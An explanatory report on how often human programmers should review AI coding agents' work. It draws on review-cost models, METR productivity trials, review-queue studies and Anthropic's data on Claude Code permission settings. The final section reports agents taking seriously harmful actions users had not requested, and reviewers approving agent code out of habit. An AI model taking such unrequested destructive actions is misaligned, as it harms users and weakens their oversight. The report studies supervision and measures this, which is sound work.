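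The model overestimates how often retries succeed, because it treats attempts as independent, while agents fail some tasks every time. If this agent can never write the refund code, the reviewer will keep rejecting it until a programmer writes it by hand. Small parts help here too, since the programmer then has to write only that part. But the model also overestimates the rework when a job is reviewed as a whole, because a programmer who finds one wrong function would normally ask the agent to fix it and keep the rest.

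A finished job can also be easier to check than its parts. The company can compare a month of new invoices with the old ones only once most of the code exists. Suppose this comparison catches 95% of faulty jobs. If the company relies on the comparison alone, the result is correct 95% of the time and takes about 15 hours of work. If a programmer first reviews the eight parts and catches 80% of the faulty ones, the result is correct 99% of the time and takes about 10 hours of work, even if the agent redoes all eight parts whenever the comparison fails.

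### When parts are too small

Part of the cost of a review doesn't shrink with the part. The programmer has to stop other work, recall what the part is for, open the files and run the tests. Suppose this takes ten minutes per review, and reading takes another six minutes for each hour of human time in the part. With an 80% catch rate, the costs are:

| Number of parts | Length of each | Programmer's time | Agent's work | Accepted job is right |
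|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 1 h 37 min | 13.3 hours | 83% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 1 h 29 min | 10.4 hours | 85% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 h 41 min | 9.2 hours | 86% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 2 h 17 min | 8.6 hours | 87% |
| 16 | 30 minutes | 3 h 35 min | 8.3 hours | 87% |
| 40 | 12 minutes | 7 h 34 min | 8.1 hours | 87% |

If the programmer reviews each of the forty steps separately, the reviews take almost as long as doing the job by hand. Splitting the job into forty parts instead of eight adds more than five hours of review and saves about half an hour of the agent's work. On these numbers, two parts take the least of the programmer's time, though one or four would take only about ten minutes more. Eight parts take 36 minutes more than four, which is worthwhile if the programmer catches noticeably more faults in one-hour parts than in two-hour ones.

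More reviews also produce more false alarms. The machine reviewers tested by Shen and colleagues rejected 8.6% of correct changes. At that rate, forty reviews of correct parts would produce about three false alarms, and someone would have to look into each.

### How a longer horizon changes the interval

A better agent needs fewer checks, and the same model gives a rough rule for how many. Let f be the fixed time each review takes, T the agent's 50% horizon, and w the cost of redoing an hour of work, measured in hours of the programmer's time. If a part of length L is much shorter than the horizon, the reviewer rejects it with a probability of about 0.69cL/T, and each rejection costs wL. For each hour of work, reviews and rework together cost

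f/L + 0.69cwL/T.

The first term falls as parts get longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when

L = √(fT / 0.69cw).

Suppose each review has a fixed overhead of ten minutes, the catch rate is 80%, and redoing an hour of work counts as half an hour of the programmer's time, including computing, delay and the second reading. The best length for a part is then about 2.2 hours for an agent with an eight-hour horizon and 4.4 hours for one with a 32-hour horizon. A fourfold increase in the horizon only doubles the best length because a longer part takes more work to redo when it fails. Engineers use a similar square-root rule to decide how often a long computer calculation should save its progress.

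If the company instead wants to keep each part's success rate at 92%, it can lengthen the parts in proportion to the horizon, from one hour to four.

The company has to base the horizon on its own kind of work. Even inside OpenAI, an eight-hour horizon would have been too long in October, when agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The formula also leaves out the harm from faults the reviewer misses, so it suits work that is easy to correct later. Reviewing at equal intervals is rarely ideal. The company would do better to check the conversion function as soon as it exists, since nearly everything else relies on it, and again before the new code charges a real customer.

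### Whether AI still saves time after the checking

METR points out that to estimate how much time an agent saves, researchers have to measure how long a person spends prompting it, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. A trial that times whole tasks includes all of this in one measurement.

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

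That result is out of date. The best models then had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and developers have since moved to agents that do far more of the work. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

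METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and the real speedup is probably larger than the measured one. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people.

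Agents also make working time harder to define. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran, then found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Others said the finished work differed when they used AI, for example in the number of tests or the amount of documentation. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, and 6% overall. One version, which deliberately used values that favour AI, gave 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The 19% slowdown is therefore no reason for the billing company to avoid agents today, but METR's second trial doesn't give a reliable figure to replace it. Neither trial varied how much work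 people reviewed at a time, so neither shows how large a part should be.

METR is considering other designs, including shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or nothing. It has also surveyed developers, asking separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. But METR (2026) warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

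That warning applies to a survey by Atlassian, which makes project-management software. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that year, so the drop probably doesn't mean that AI became less useful. Developers may have stopped comparing their work with how they worked before AI, or they may now count the time they spend on checking. The survey also found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do, so some of the time that developers save may become extra work for the people above them.

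### Small batches and long queues

DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams work, recommends working in small batches, which it considers especially valuable for teams that use AI. Google Cloud says that small batches increase AI's benefits to product performance and reduce friction for development teams. InfoQ (2026), summarising DORA's research, adds that smaller changes improve the quality of code review and make releases less risky.

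DORA also found that AI-assisted teams performed better when they often used rollback, which restores an earlier version of the code. This fits the model above, since rollback makes a rejected part less work to redo. However, DORA's findings are associations between habits and results. Well-run teams may both work in small batches and get more out of AI for other reasons. The findings support smaller parts in general, but don't show whether the billing company should use four or eight.

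Without such a rule, AI tends to make changes larger. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154% larger. The last two figures together imply that these teams changed about five times as much code to complete 21% more tasks. Review time per pull request rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. Other differences between the teams could explain some of this.

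Much of the time a review takes is waiting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects over seven months of 2025. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review was 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's record and 13.5 hours in the second half. If the billing company split the job into eight parts, each reviewed before the next began, waits of 3.9 hours would add about 31 hours to the job, and waits of 13.5 hours would add 108. The company could shorten the delay by letting the agent work on discounts while the refund code waits for review.

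The same reviewers approved agents' pull requests more often over time, from 30% in the first half to 37% in the second. Most of their other reviews were comments without a verdict. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think growing workloads led people to approve out of habit. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all the agents received updates in 2025. If the updates improved the code, that could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments.

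Machine reviewers respond much sooner than human ones. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests reviewed by the same or another AI system. The median wait for the first review was 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and 1.2 minutes when the products differed. An automatic review after every part therefore adds little delay, and the company can have its programmers do fewer, larger checks.

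Studies disagree on whether agents' changes get through review faster than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge in every month it covered. They were also more likely to receive no review, though this gap was shrinking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only negligible differences in time to merge and number of comments. Both studies describe open-source projects, where review rules may be looser than in a company that handles payments.

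More recent company data suggest that unfinished work is piling up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents data on more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. The data come from CircleCI, which sells automated testing and publishes the newsletter. Since the first quarter, activity had grown by 40% on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, but by only 17% on main branches, which hold the shared version of the code. Tests on main branches were passing more often, so broken code is not the obvious explanation. Teams also described pressure on reviews in a JetBrains report on software delivery, which is covered in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

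Under Little's law, a result from 1961, the average time a piece of work takes in a stable system equals the amount of work in progress divided by the rate at which people finish it. A team that finishes ten changes a week and has 20 in progress takes two weeks per change, on average. If agents let the team have 40 changes in progress but it still finishes ten a week, each change takes four weeks.

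Where people use agents heavily, the agents can run for many more hours than the people work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. If researchers spent ten minutes reviewing each hour of agent work, reviewing would take about half their day.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed data on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let every action run automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%.

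Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but even experienced users let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption, and the data don't measure how many errors they missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

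About a third of the interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. At the billing company, such a question might be whether to round tax per item or per order, and answering it then would take far less work than finding the mismatch in finished code. However, Claude classified the reasons, and nobody checked whether the agent had stopped at the right moments.

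Inside Anthropic, people intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

Users have continued to cut back on manual approvals. By the middle of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. In August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default. It blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

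Anthropic compared manual approval with an automated check in sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm, so the check may not be responsible for the whole difference.

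Fewer approvals during the work can mean more review afterwards. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, those using it produced about 25% more pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents run overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.
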